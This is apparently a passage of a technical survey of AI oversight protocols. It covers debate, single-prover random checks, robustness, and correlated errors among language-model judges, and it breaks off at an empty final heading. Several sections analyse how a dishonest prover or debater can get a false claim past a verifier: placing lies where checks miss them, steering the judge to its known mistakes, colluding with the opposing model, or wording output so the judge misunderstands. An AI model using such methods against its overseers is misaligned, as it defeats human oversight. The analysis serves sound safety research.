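Every debate protocol needs a debater B that is able and willing to expose A's mistakes. Chen and colleagues think this requirement may be too strong. The two models would have to be equally capable, training would have to give them good reasons to oppose each other, and one would have to be truthful. The last condition worries them most, because it depends on the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may hold for some tasks but not others. They therefore remove B, leaving one debater, the prover, and let the verifier check a random sample of the judge's supposed answers.

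### Why a black box defeats a single prover

The 1992 theorem mentioned at the start shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE. The proof turns logic into algebra. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual results for 0 and 1, but one can also evaluate them at other numbers, such as x = 5 and y = 3. The other numbers help because two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points. A false claim about a polynomial is therefore wrong at almost every point, and the verifier can expose it by testing one point chosen at random from a large range.

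This test fails when the formula includes a judge's answers. The judge can say whether step 612 of an argument is sound. In binary, 612 is 1001100100, so the judge's answer is a function of ten digits, each 0 or 1. At a random point, the verifier would need the judge's answer about a step whose first digit is a number such as 7, and no such step exists. If the judge answered anyway, that answer would not have to be consistent with its other answers.

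Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (2025) that no cleverer method works for every computation. ROM is the random oracle model, in which the black box picks each answer at random, independently of the others. A succinct argument is a protocol whose verifier works much faster than the computation it checks. The result holds even if the verifier and prover exchange many messages, and even if the verifier only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

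*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses a drug candidate that has to pass every one of a series of laboratory tests to illustrate the kind of computation behind this result, in which every answer matters. Suppose there are 1,000 tests and the candidate fails one. The prover can send the same messages it would have sent if the candidate had passed them all. The verifier will notice only if it repeats the failed test, and it doesn't know which one that is, so it has to repeat 990 of the tests to notice with probability 99%.

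The argument of 1,000 necessary steps has the same form. Debate works for such an argument because B can name the bad step. Chen and colleagues instead limit their protocol to computations in which a few false answers don't matter.

### What robustness requires

Suppose first that the computation M fixes all its ℓ questions before it receives any answers. M is ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the judge's answers never changes M's output on any problem.

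Whether a majority count is robust depends on its margin, as with the 999 studies of a treatment discussed earlier. For a simple count like that, the verifier can check the margin. With ε = 2%, up to 19 of the 999 reports may be false, so the verifier can demand a list of at least 519 supporting studies. If no more than 19 entries are false, at least 500 studies support the treatment. However, the verifier also rejects true claims with a smaller majority.

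Robustness is harder to define when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose M asks 100 questions about the safety of a prescription. The first is whether the patient is a child, and the other 99 are about either children's doses or adults' doses. A false answer to the first question replaces the other 99, so one lie changes every entry in the list. Chen and colleagues count this as one change. They divide the questions into levels, each depending only on answers from earlier levels. An adversary changes some of the judge's answers in the first level. M uses the altered answers to choose its second-level questions, the judge answers them, and the adversary can change some of those answers too. M is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever the adversary makes at most εℓ changes across all levels. With ε = 1%, the adversary could change the answer about the patient's age, so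 M would have to give the same output for a child as for an adult, which a useful check often wouldn't do.

### Committing before the checks

The simplest protocol in the paper protects against provers with limited computing power.

1. The prover runs M from beginning to end and writes down all ℓ questions with their answers.
2. It compresses this list into a short code and sends the code to the verifier. To do this it uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same string. The prover hashes neighbouring entries together, then neighbouring results, until a single string remains. Later it can reveal any entry along with the hashes that link it to the code, but it can't alter the entry.
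3. The prover proves that it knows a list that matches the code, and that M, given the answers in this list, asks exactly the listed questions and accepts.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random, and the prover reveals the entries there.
5. The verifier puts those questions to the judge and accepts if every answer agrees with the list.

Step 3 avoids the earlier difficulty because the statement to prove doesn't involve the judge. Whether M accepts a given list of answers is an ordinary mathematical question, which the prover can settle in a short exchange using a method Kilian published in 1992. The prover "knows" the list in the sense that anyone who could rewind it and run it again with different challenges could recover the whole list from its replies. It has therefore committed to one list before it learns which positions the verifier will check, so it can't use that information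 to decide where to put false answers.

If more than a fraction ε of the entries are false, all 2/ε checks miss them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 0.136. If at most a fraction ε are false, robustness guarantees that M would also accept with the judge's real answers. Allowing for the small chance that the prover breaks the cryptography, Chen and colleagues bound the chance of accepting a false claim at 1/2, and more checks reduce that chance.

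If 1% of the answers are false, 459 random checks miss all the false ones with probability 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 0.99%. This number doesn't depend on the length of the list, so 459 checks are also enough for a million questions or a billion. For a list of 1,000 answers, ten of them false, 368 checks are enough if the verifier never checks the same answer twice. But the protocol doesn't help with the argument of 1,000 necessary steps, because ε has to be below 1/1,000 and the protocol would then require more than 2,000 checks, while checking every answer once would take only 1,000.

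Robustness protects only against false claims. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, an honest prover passes every check whether or not M is robust. But if the judge errs independently on 1% of answers, an honest prover passes all 459 checks only about 1% of the time. Repeating the question at each check and taking the majority answer fixes this. For a judge who errs with probability 0.2, 60 answers per check keep the total chance of a wrong majority below 1%. This takes 27,540 answers, whereas voting on every entry in a list of a million takes 103 million.

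The prover can carry out step 3 only if M is a circuit of logical operations with a short description, so someone would first have to translate any instructions written in ordinary language into one. Chen and colleagues report no experiments. They leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust and whether the protocol can run efficiently in practice. They also ask what to do when nobody can describe M at all, as may happen when people train an AI system to do something they can't do themselves.

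### Provers with unlimited computing power

A prover with unlimited computing power could find two lists with the same hash, then choose which one to reveal after seeing which positions the verifier checks. To withstand such a prover, Chen and colleagues use interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long input but still rejects with high probability if the input differs from every acceptable one in at least a fraction ε of its entries. Robustness ensures that if the claim is false, the true list of questions and answers is this far from every list that would make M accept.

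Such a proof assumes that the input already exists, but here the prover supplies entries on request and may lie about them. If M's questions don't depend on earlier answers, two more checks are enough. The verifier asks the judge to confirm the answers it receives, and the prover gives a conventional proof that the questions follow from the original problem. These checks force the prover to send the true entries, so the prover doesn't have to commit to anything beforehand.

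When questions depend on earlier answers, the verifier can't confirm a second-level question without the first-level answers, and the protocol is meant to avoid making it read all of them. A second proof of proximity can show that the question follows from some list close to the true list of first-level answers. But many lists are that close, and they may lead to different second-level questions, so the prover could switch between them depending on what the verifier asks.

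Checksums prevent this. At the start, the prover sends a checksum for each level, calculated so that no two different lists close to the true one can share it. This commits the prover to at most one nearby list per level. The checksums are safe because no matching lists exist within the permitted distance, whereas a hash relies on matching texts being hard to find. They are longer than hashes, and their length grows roughly in proportion to εℓ, the number of false answers that M can tolerate. The judge also answers more questions, because the prover has to give a separate proof for each of the d levels.

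### A judge that is a polynomial

Another protocol in the paper requires the oracle's answers to be values of a low-degree polynomial that is defined over a large range of numbers, not just at real questions. This protocol does not require M to be robust. The prover commits to a polynomial G whose value at i is M's i-th question, and to a polynomial F whose value at i is the answer. The prover also proves that M accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier picks a random point u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and queries the oracle once to check that its answer to G(u) is F(u).

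If any answer is false, F differs from the correct polynomial and agrees with it at very few points. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, there are at most 10⁸ such points. If the check picks a point at random from 2¹²⁸, the chance that the two agree there is at most about 3 in 10³¹.

A human judge can't take part, because G(u) will almost never be a real question. The protocol suits a database better, since a standard method extends any table of 0s and 1s to a low-degree polynomial. But the value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the table, so answering the query requires processing the whole database. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step toward protocols for oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

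Chiesa and colleagues instead have the judge digitally sign each answer, so the verifier can confirm that the answer came from the judge without asking again. They want to verify results without exposing confidential data, which random checks may reveal because asking whether a molecule binds to its target discloses the molecule's structure. Signatures work well for a laboratory that certifies its own results, but they save a person little time, because the person has to sign every answer M uses and the prover can't substitute a model's prediction of what the person would say. A signature also guarantees only where an answer came from, not that it is correct.

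The table compares the number of answers the verifier needs from the judge for a fixed chance of error.

| Protocol | Answers from the judge | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| One prover, any computation | up to all ℓ | no further assumption |
| Robust M, questions fixed in advance, unlimited prover | order of 1/ε | ε-robustness |
| Robust M, d levels of questions, unlimited prover | order of d/ε, times logarithmic factors | ε-robustness |
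| Robust M, prover with limited computing power | 2/ε | ε-robustness and a secure hash function |
| Low-degree oracle, prover with limited computing power | 1 | an oracle that also answers at points that are not real questions, and secure cryptography |
| Signed answers, prover with limited computing power | no repeat answers, but the judge signs all ℓ for the prover | a trustworthy signer and a secure hash function |
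| Doubly-efficient debate, consistent judge | a constant number | an honest opponent that can find the mistake |

### One budget for mistakes and lies

The protocols for robust computations establish what M would output given the judge's own answers, including the wrong ones. For the verdict to match the truth, M's error margin must be large enough for both the judge's mistakes and the prover's lies.

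Suppose M fixes its questions in advance and would reach the same output if up to a fraction ε of the true answers changed. The judge is wrong on a fraction η of these questions, and the prover's list differs from the judge's answers on a fraction λ. An entry can be false only if the judge was wrong or the prover misreported the judge, so at most a fraction η + λ of the entries are false. The verdict is therefore right whenever

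η + λ ≤ ε.

If ε = 2% and η = 1%, the prover may misreport at most 1% of the answers. To keep the chance of missing a higher misreporting rate below 1%, the verifier then needs 459 checks, compared with 228 if the judge were perfect. The number of checks rises steeply as η approaches ε, to 919 at η = 1.5% and 4,603 at η = 1.9%. At η = 2%, a single misreported answer could change the verdict, so the verifier would have to check the whole list.

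The judge's mistakes need not be random or independent, because the sum is the same wherever they fall. This is close to Irving's assumption of "not too many errors in unknown places", except that only errors on the questions M asks count. If the judge is wrong on more of those questions than η allows, the random checks will not reveal it, since a prover that repeats the judge's mistakes passes all of them. But if the judge is consistently wrong on 1% of the entries, a truthful list passes 459 checks only about once in a hundred attempts.

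The simple sum no longer works if later questions depend on earlier answers. In the prescription example, one false answer switches M from asking about adults' doses to asking about children's, which the judge may know much less about. The limit η must then hold for every set of questions the prover can reach with its allowed lies, as well as for the questions M would ask if every answer were true.

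### Flaws too rare to sample

Suppose one entry in a list of a million is false. Checking 459 entries at random has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of finding it, while an opponent who knows where it is needs to ask only one question. The false entry does no harm if M is robust, but in many important checks a single failure decides the result. For example, a program of a million lines is insecure if an attacker can exploit a mistake in just one of them.

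Defenders of debate can therefore reply to Chen and colleagues that, with an opponent, a judge can check computations that can't be checked by sampling. The constant number of human judgements described in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* is enough even when every answer in the computation matters.

That answer depends on an opponent who can find the flaw, and an obfuscated argument, as described in *Debate update*, can prevent this. Random checks gain no advantage from this problem, because the prover in Chen and colleagues' protocol has to run M in full and write out every question and answer. If the prover can do that, an honest B with similar computing power can do the same and look for the first entry where the two lists differ. Random checks don't help when the list is too long to write out, because the prover can't commit to it.

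The rest of their objection concerns B's training and how well B can predict the judge. To compare the lists, B must predict the judge's answers about as well as A does. If B predicts them badly, it will challenge correct entries and overlook false ones. If B has learned to cooperate with A, it may not object at all, and a false claim then wins without the judge answering any questions. The 459 random checks do not depend on a second model's predictions or training.

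## Who chooses the question the judge answers

An opponent who can find the one false entry in a million can also find the one question the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge is right about 999 of the 1,000 steps in an argument and wrongly rejects step 612. The mistake affects one debate in a thousand if the verifier picks a step at random, but it can affect every debate if B picks the step. A low average error rate therefore protects a protocol only if nobody can steer the judge toward the questions the judge gets wrong.

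### Normal questions and debate questions

Irving distinguishes two distributions of questions on which a judge's error rate could be measured. The natural distribution consists of the questions people normally receive, and the induced distribution consists of those that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. He expects the two to be very different, and warns that odd behaviour by the debaters could concentrate the judge's questions in a tiny part of the natural distribution. A judge could then answer 99.9% of natural questions correctly but get most of the questions in a debate wrong.

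How bad this can get depends on how strongly debate favours particular questions. Let μ(x) be the probability of question x in normal use and ν(x) its probability in debate. Suppose no question is more than C times as likely in debate, so that ν(x) ≤ Cμ(x) for every x. If E is the set of questions the judge gets wrong, and μ(E) is at most ε, adding up over E gives

ν(E) = Σ ν(x) ≤ C × Σ μ(x) = Cμ(E) ≤ Cε.

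With ε = 0.1% and C = 50, the judge may be wrong on up to 5% of the questions in a debate. The debaters reach this bound if they ask each misjudged question 50 times as often and the others slightly less often. If C is 1,000 or more, the judge may be wrong on every question.

A value of 50 for C is not extreme. Suppose 2% of the questions people normally put to the judge are about whether one step of an argument follows from another, and debates contain only such questions. Each of these questions is then 50 times as common in debates as in normal use. If all the judge's mistakes are on these questions, its error rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, even if the debaters don't favour the ones it gets wrong. If they do, C rises further.

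Limiting the average of the ratio ν(x)/μ(x) gives much less protection than limiting the ratio for every question. If the average over the questions in debates is at most S, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ν(E) ≤ √(Sε). For S = 50 and ε = 0.1%, this bound is 22%. It is that high because a few rare questions may have become far more than 50 times as common.

Irving notes that the induced distribution is easier to know, since it can be observed from how trained debaters behave. It also takes fewer checks to test. Suppose we want to show with 95% confidence that the judge errs on less than 1% of debate questions. Doing this through the Cε bound, with C = 50, requires an error rate below 0.02% in normal use, which takes about 15,000 checked answers without a mistake to establish. Checking answers from actual debates takes only 300 without a mistake. But the result applies only to those debaters.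 Further training rewards a debater for finding questions that the judge gets wrong in its favour, so someone has to keep repeating the test.

Old test results may also be a poor guide because the work itself is new. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that AI agents are likely to make errors unlike human mistakes. A judge with a good record of reviewing people's work may have had little practice with such errors.

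### A verdict from a few bits

When the judge answers fewer questions, the choice of questions matters more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues study how few are enough in their 2026 work on the cost of oversight. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, from the problem and the debate together, to reach the right verdict whenever one side plays honestly. The debate itself can be any length.

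Their bound of log₂(size) + 3 bits comes from the debate over one disputed step, where each step is a gate in a circuit. If the circuit is shallow, the debaters can instead start from the output and take turns choosing one of the current gate's two inputs until they reach a single bit of the original problem. The verifier reads their choices and that bit, so it reads at most d + 1 bits, where d is the circuit's depth.

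For every problem that debate can decide with a polynomially long exchange and a polynomial-time verifier, the verifier needs to read only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show this by adding a step to the end of any such debate, however much its verifier reads. A writes out the verifier's computation gate by gate, B names a gate that A got wrong, and a new verifier checks only that gate. The original verifier's circuit has polynomially many gates, so naming one takes O(log n) bits.

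The converse also holds. A verifier that reads ℓ bits, choosing each position based on what it has read so far, can look at fewer than 2^ℓ different positions over all possible debates, which is polynomial in n if ℓ is of order log n. The debaters can skip the rounds that the verifier never reads, and a table of polynomial size can hold the verifier's whole behaviour. The functions with logarithmic query complexity are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of fixed advice for each input length.

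Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 queries for a problem of a million bits, whatever its complexity. That is log₂ of a million, the minimum for any function that depends on every bit. The size bound is higher for larger circuits, for example 43 bits for 10¹² gates.

The verifier can read so few bits only because the debaters decide where it looks. If it always read the same 13 bits, it would ignore all the others, but when the debaters' messages direct it, the 13 bits can be drawn from thousands of positions. Randomness reduces the number of readings only slightly, since a verifier with an error of at most 1/3 still needs at least log₂ n − 3 readings when the function depends on every bit.

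The proof of that last result also shows why one wrong reading can overturn the verdict. Suppose two problems differ in a single bit and have opposite answers, and one debater plays honestly for the first problem while the other plays honestly for the second. The transcript is then a possible debate about either problem, with a different side lying in each case. The verifier can identify the liar only by reading the bit that differs, and if it misreads that bit, it must rule for the liar. This is true of every protocol in their model, not just the one with gates. A debater can therefore exploit a judge's mistake by arguing exactly as an honest debater would if the mistake were true.

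Suppose the circuit has 1,024 gates, so the verifier reads 13 bits, and it misreads each bit independently with probability 1%. If A is honest, misreading the ten bits that name the gate does no harm because every gate is correct. Only the last three bits matter, so A loses at most 3% of the time. If A is lying about one gate, misreading its name makes the verifier check a correct gate instead. An error in any of the 13 bits can then let A win, so A may win with a false claim up to 12% of the time.

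Reading every bit three times and taking the majority lowers the total risk to less than 0.4% and takes 39 readings. For larger circuits, the repetitions per bit need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of bits, which itself grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size. Repetition can therefore correct misreadings that occur independently each time, with few extra readings. In practice, a program would read the name of the gate, and the judge's mistakes would enter at the disputed step. If the judge holds a false belief about that step, rereading it doesn't help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how questions put to human judgement would affect the total.

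### Letting chance choose

If neither debater can influence which question is asked, C is automatically limited. In the debate of Li and colleagues, B draws a sub-question at random, with probabilities set by A's answers. When A claims that 66 of 99 papers support it, B draws each of the 66 with probability 1/66, compared with 1/99 if it drew from all the papers. No paper is more than 1.5 times as likely to be drawn, so C = 1.5. Over five levels of such splits, C is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

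A program could do this drawing, which would prevent a dishonest B from steering the debate toward the judge's mistakes. But even with C = 7.6, if the judge is persistently wrong on 0.1% of the bottom questions, a truthful A may lose up to 0.76% of its runs, while the theorem guarantees only that a liar loses at least one run in 1,024, or about 0.098%. To guarantee that a truthful A loses less often than that, the judge's error rate must be below about 0.013%.

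In protocols that use random checks with a single prover, the verifier alone chooses the question. The newest version, by Guan and colleagues, needs no cryptography and still requires only on the order of 1/ε answers from the judge. The prover writes out its list of answers in an encoded form and keeps it. Before each question about the list, the verifier restores the prover to its state when it finished writing, which fixes its replies just as Irving's frozen copy of B does. The computation also has to be robust only on the problem at hand. For example, a majority count of 999 studies qualifies when 666 of them agree, even though the same count would be fragile if only 500 did. The verifier still has to make sure that the margin is wide.

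Guan and colleagues tested this with the kind of judge used in the 2018 experiment, a classifier that sees six pixels of a handwritten digit. The debaters chose the pixels in 2018, but here the computation showed the judge many random selections from one image and reported whether the judge classified most of them as a given digit. On 50 images, the verifier's median number of questions stayed between 74 and 80 as the number of selections rose from 256 to 67 million, because the margin of the vote barely changed. When changing about 30% of the answers would not change the result of the vote, the verifier needs roughly 76 checks to reach the target error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. The experiment measured how many questions it takes to check the vote, not whether the result was the right digit. If an image misled the classifier on most selections, the wrong result would still pass every check.

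The prover can still influence the questions when the verifier chooses entries at random. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a long legal contract. The verifier can choose clauses at random, but the model wrote all of them and could have worded many in ways that the judge misunderstands.

### Three persistent mistakes

Suppose the judge is wrong about steps 140, 612 and 907 of the 1,000-step argument and gives the same answers however often the verifier asks. Either the three steps are sound and the judge rejects them, or they are unsound and the judge approves them. The other 997 steps are sound, and the judge approves them. The outcome depends on whether the conclusion needs every step to be sound, as in a chain of deductions, or only more than half of them, as when 1,000 separate findings support a claim.

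Suppose a debate is decided by one disputed step, and the judge wrongly rejects three of 1,000 sound steps. If A truthfully reports that all 1,000 are sound, B can point to step 612, one of the three, and A loses when the judge rejects it. A loses even if the conclusion needs only a majority of the steps, because the verifier checks only the disputed one.

If A reports the judge's answers instead, it marks three steps as unsound and B has nothing to point to. A passes, but the verdict is right only if the computation tolerates three errors. The majority does, because 997 steps are still in favour, but the chain doesn't, so a sound argument comes out as unsound. The chain also fails if the judge wrongly approves three unsound steps. An honest B knows that step 612 is unsound and points to it, but the judge approves it and the false conclusion stands.

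Doubly-efficient debate with a noisy judge gives the same results. If A truthfully forecasts that people will approve step 612, the forecast is off by 1, which is hundreds of times the tolerance, and more samples only make A's defeat more certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked in 2023 which computations debate can verify when the judge errs on an arbitrary set of questions of limited size. Debate can verify at least the computations that tolerate errors on every such set, provided that A reports the judge's answers.

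In prover-estimator debate, a truthful B can lose because of the judge's mistakes. Only A chooses which sub-question to pursue, so only A can steer the debate to those mistakes. Suppose the judge approves step 612, which is unsound, and B truthfully puts its probability at zero. A replies that this is too low, picks step 612 and wins the full stake. To avoid the loss, B has to predict the judge's answer instead of the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the judge as a fixed function from questions to answers, so their theorem covers persistent mistakes only by counting them as correct.

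The protocol of Li and colleagues rejects the chain if A defends it, because the chain's fractional block sensitivity is 1,000, but it does not stop A from attacking the chain. Suppose all the steps are sound and A claims that the argument fails at step 612. The sensitivity of A's argument is only 1. B has to pick step 612, the judge wrongly agrees that it is unsound, and A wins. Low sensitivity makes the judge likely to inspect a lie, but that does not help if the judge believes it.

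With the majority, the sensitivity is 2 and B should pick one of the 1,000 steps at random. A truthful A then runs into one of the judge's three mistakes in 0.3% of runs. Seven runs are enough to catch a liar more than 99% of the time, and a truthful A loses at least one of them about 2% of the time. If a dishonest B instead always picks step 612, where the judge is wrong, a truthful A loses all seven.

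Irving's rewriting rule defeats both the false chain and the false attack on a sound one. With ε = 1% and equal weights, B may overturn ten answers but needs to overturn only three to correct the judge. The majority survives easily, but sound chains also lose, as they do under a limit on sensitivity.

Random checks cannot be used for the chain because it is not robust. For the majority, a truthful list differs from the judge's answers in three places. If the verifier makes 459 checks and requires perfect agreement, a truthful prover passes about 25% of the time. But a majority of 1,000 sound findings tolerates far more than 1% of false entries, so the verifier could allow some mismatches. If it makes 81 checks and allows up to two mismatches, a truthful prover fails about 0.2% of the time, and a list that disagrees with the judge on 10% of entries passes less than 1% of the time.

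A debate could be equally lenient by requiring B to name four steps that the judge rejects. A truthful A would then win, since the judge rejects only three sound steps. But A would also win with a chain that has a single unsound step, so this rule again suits only arguments whose conclusions still hold despite several errors.

### Protocols against each kind of error

In the table below, "proved" means the verdict is true, not just that it matches the judge's answers. It includes results that follow from a theorem combined with a majority vote. "With votes" means asking each question repeatedly, with an error rate below one half on every question. Persistent errors are fixed wrong answers, wherever they happen to fall. Adversarially placed errors are fixed wrong answers to at most a share ε of the questions, placed where they do the most harm. M is the computation under debate.

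| Protocol | Independent errors | Persistent errors | Adversarially placed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate over one disputed step | Proved, with votes | Proved if M tolerates them and A reports the judge's answers; fails for a chain | Proved if M tolerates every such set; fails for a chain |
| Doubly-efficient debate, noisy judge | Proved if M is K-Lipschitz and the error rate is low on every question | As above, if M is also K-Lipschitz | As above, if M is also K-Lipschitz |
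| Reading log₂(size) + 3 bits | Proved, with repeated readings | Fails if the verifier always misreads a decisive bit | Fails: one misread bit is enough |
| Prover-estimator debate | Unknown; the last round needs votes | Unknown; the theorem treats the judge's answers as true | Unknown |
| Debate with a limit on sensitivity | Proved, with votes | Fails, even at a sensitivity of 1 | Fails, and a smaller share is enough in deeper trees |
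| Rewriting rule, unlimited debaters | False claims lose, with votes | False claims lose if the errors weigh at most ε; true claims need arguments that tolerate 2ε | Same as for persistent errors |
| Rewriting rule, limited debaters | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Random checks, questions fixed in advance | Proved for robust M, with votes | Proved if the judge's mistakes and the prover's lies together stay within M's margin; a truthful prover may fail | Same as for persistent errors |

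## Whether real judges' errors are independent and rare

How real judges err determines which of the protocols' guarantees apply in practice. Most measurements of judge error are of language models, which can answer thousands of identical questions cheaply. These measurements are relevant because a model usually stands in for the human judge during training.

### What correlation does to a vote

Suppose the judges on a panel share a mistake on a fraction s of questions. Adding judges reduces errors on the other questions, but the majority stays wrong on that fraction. If s = 5%, a panel of a thousand is still wrong at least 5% of the time.

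Researchers usually measure shared error by c, the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The share of wrong votes on a panel of k judges varies from question to question as much as it would with

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent judges. This effective number of votes approaches 1/c as k grows. At c = 0.2, a hundred judges are worth 4.8 independent ones, and no panel is worth more than five.

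The effective number of judges doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. For example, two panels of 101 judges can both have c = 0.21, with every judge erring 20% of the time, but have different majority error rates. On the first panel, all the judges are wrong on 5% of questions, and each errs independently with probability 15.8% on the rest, so the majority is wrong 5% of the time. On the second, each judge errs independently with probability 38.4% on the harder half of the questions and 1.6% on the easier half, so the majority is wrong only about 0.4% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which shared circumstances make each member more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such cases, the error rate still approaches zero, but correlation makes it fall more slowly as judges are added.

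*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models everything the judges share as a single normally distributed factor, and fits this model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. In the model, if there is any positive dependence between judges, the panel will still make some errors no matter how large it is, because the shared factor is occasionally extreme enough to mislead most of the judges. Dependence can also change how many votes the panel should require when accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one.

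### Models that make the same mistakes

Different language models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first set (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the second (13% expected by chance). Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

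*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, an even higher figure. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. In a debate, a model that knew the answer could have argued for it, but in a majority vote it counts as only one of 15.

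A judge who answers only yes or no has just one way to be wrong, so what matters is how often two judges err on the same questions. Some overlap is inevitable. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

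where agreement takes account of the probability each model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A judge like this would tend to approve a false step in a debate if the judge had the same flaw that led the debater to make it.

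Judging one step of an argument resembles a standard language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 such questions to nine models from seven families, taking the majority of 100 human labels for each question as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.02% under independence. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of questions, about the same as the best single model, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation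 to 0.46.

Newer models are more accurate but share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A majority vote reduced their average error rate from 8% to 6.7%. If their errors had been independent, it would have reduced the rate to about 1.8%. If each round of voting in a recursive protocol reduced errors only by the same proportion as this vote, undoing a fivefold growth in errors would take about nine rounds. On 300 pairs from a safety data set, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, less than the models' average of 71%.

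| Judges | Average correlation c | Worth in independent votes | Limit, 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, whether a sentence follows (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| The same nine models, choosing the better response (Kohli) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Five smaller open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Three frontier models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
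| Ten human labels per question (Kohli) | 0.08–0.16 | 4.0–5.8 | 6–12 |

Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation between their errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, the panel's effective number of independent votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and its majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just the three frontier models from different companies was more accurate, at 93.3%. A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels. They were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed each individual judge.

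Training a model several times does not reliably produce independent judges either. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model with different random seeds, and the judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This is a problem for reliability amplification, which assumes that separately drawn agents fail independently.

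The human raters in the table look much more independent, but the comparison is biased in their favor. Kohli estimated their figure by drawing ten labels at random from the hundred collected for each question, without tracking individual people. Since the right answer is defined as whatever most of the hundred people chose, a large enough human panel is right by definition. If most people share a mistake, that mistake becomes the correct answer, and models that avoid it are marked wrong. The figures therefore measure how much people vary around the majority view, but not how often that view is false, which is the number needed to apply the theorems.

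### A million steps without an error

The strongest evidence for independent errors is the MAKER experiment, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, voted on every move until one option led by three votes, and the system made no mistakes.

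Each call gave the model the strategy for the whole puzzle, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The model only had to apply the strategy once and write down the next move and the resulting positions. Each call had only one right answer, so a program could count votes by checking whether the answers matched exactly. The same program could have solved the puzzle, which made errors easy to measure but also made a judge unnecessary.

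The system also discarded answers that were suspiciously long or badly formatted. The model sometimes went on reasoning in circles, and its answers were then much less accurate. When the system kept the long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain. Discarding them removed many of these double errors, but not all.

Before the full run, the researchers compared two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found no step that was wrong in both. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because at an error rate of around 1 in 1,000, each run has only about ten mistakes, and two runs with a correlation of 0.2 would share none about one time in ten. The full run is more convincing, because if the model had usually been wrong at even one step, the vote would probably have failed there.

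One step did come close to failing, taking 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason when most steps needed only three. If the model was wrong 40% of the time at that step, voting until one move led by three votes would have chosen the wrong move in 23% of runs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* therefore suggests rewording the prompt when resampling is not enough, and warns that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task. It also distinguishes carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and uses the puzzle to test only how well models carry out a plan. The questions that reach a judge in a debate about research are more likely to require insight.

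### Judges in actual debates

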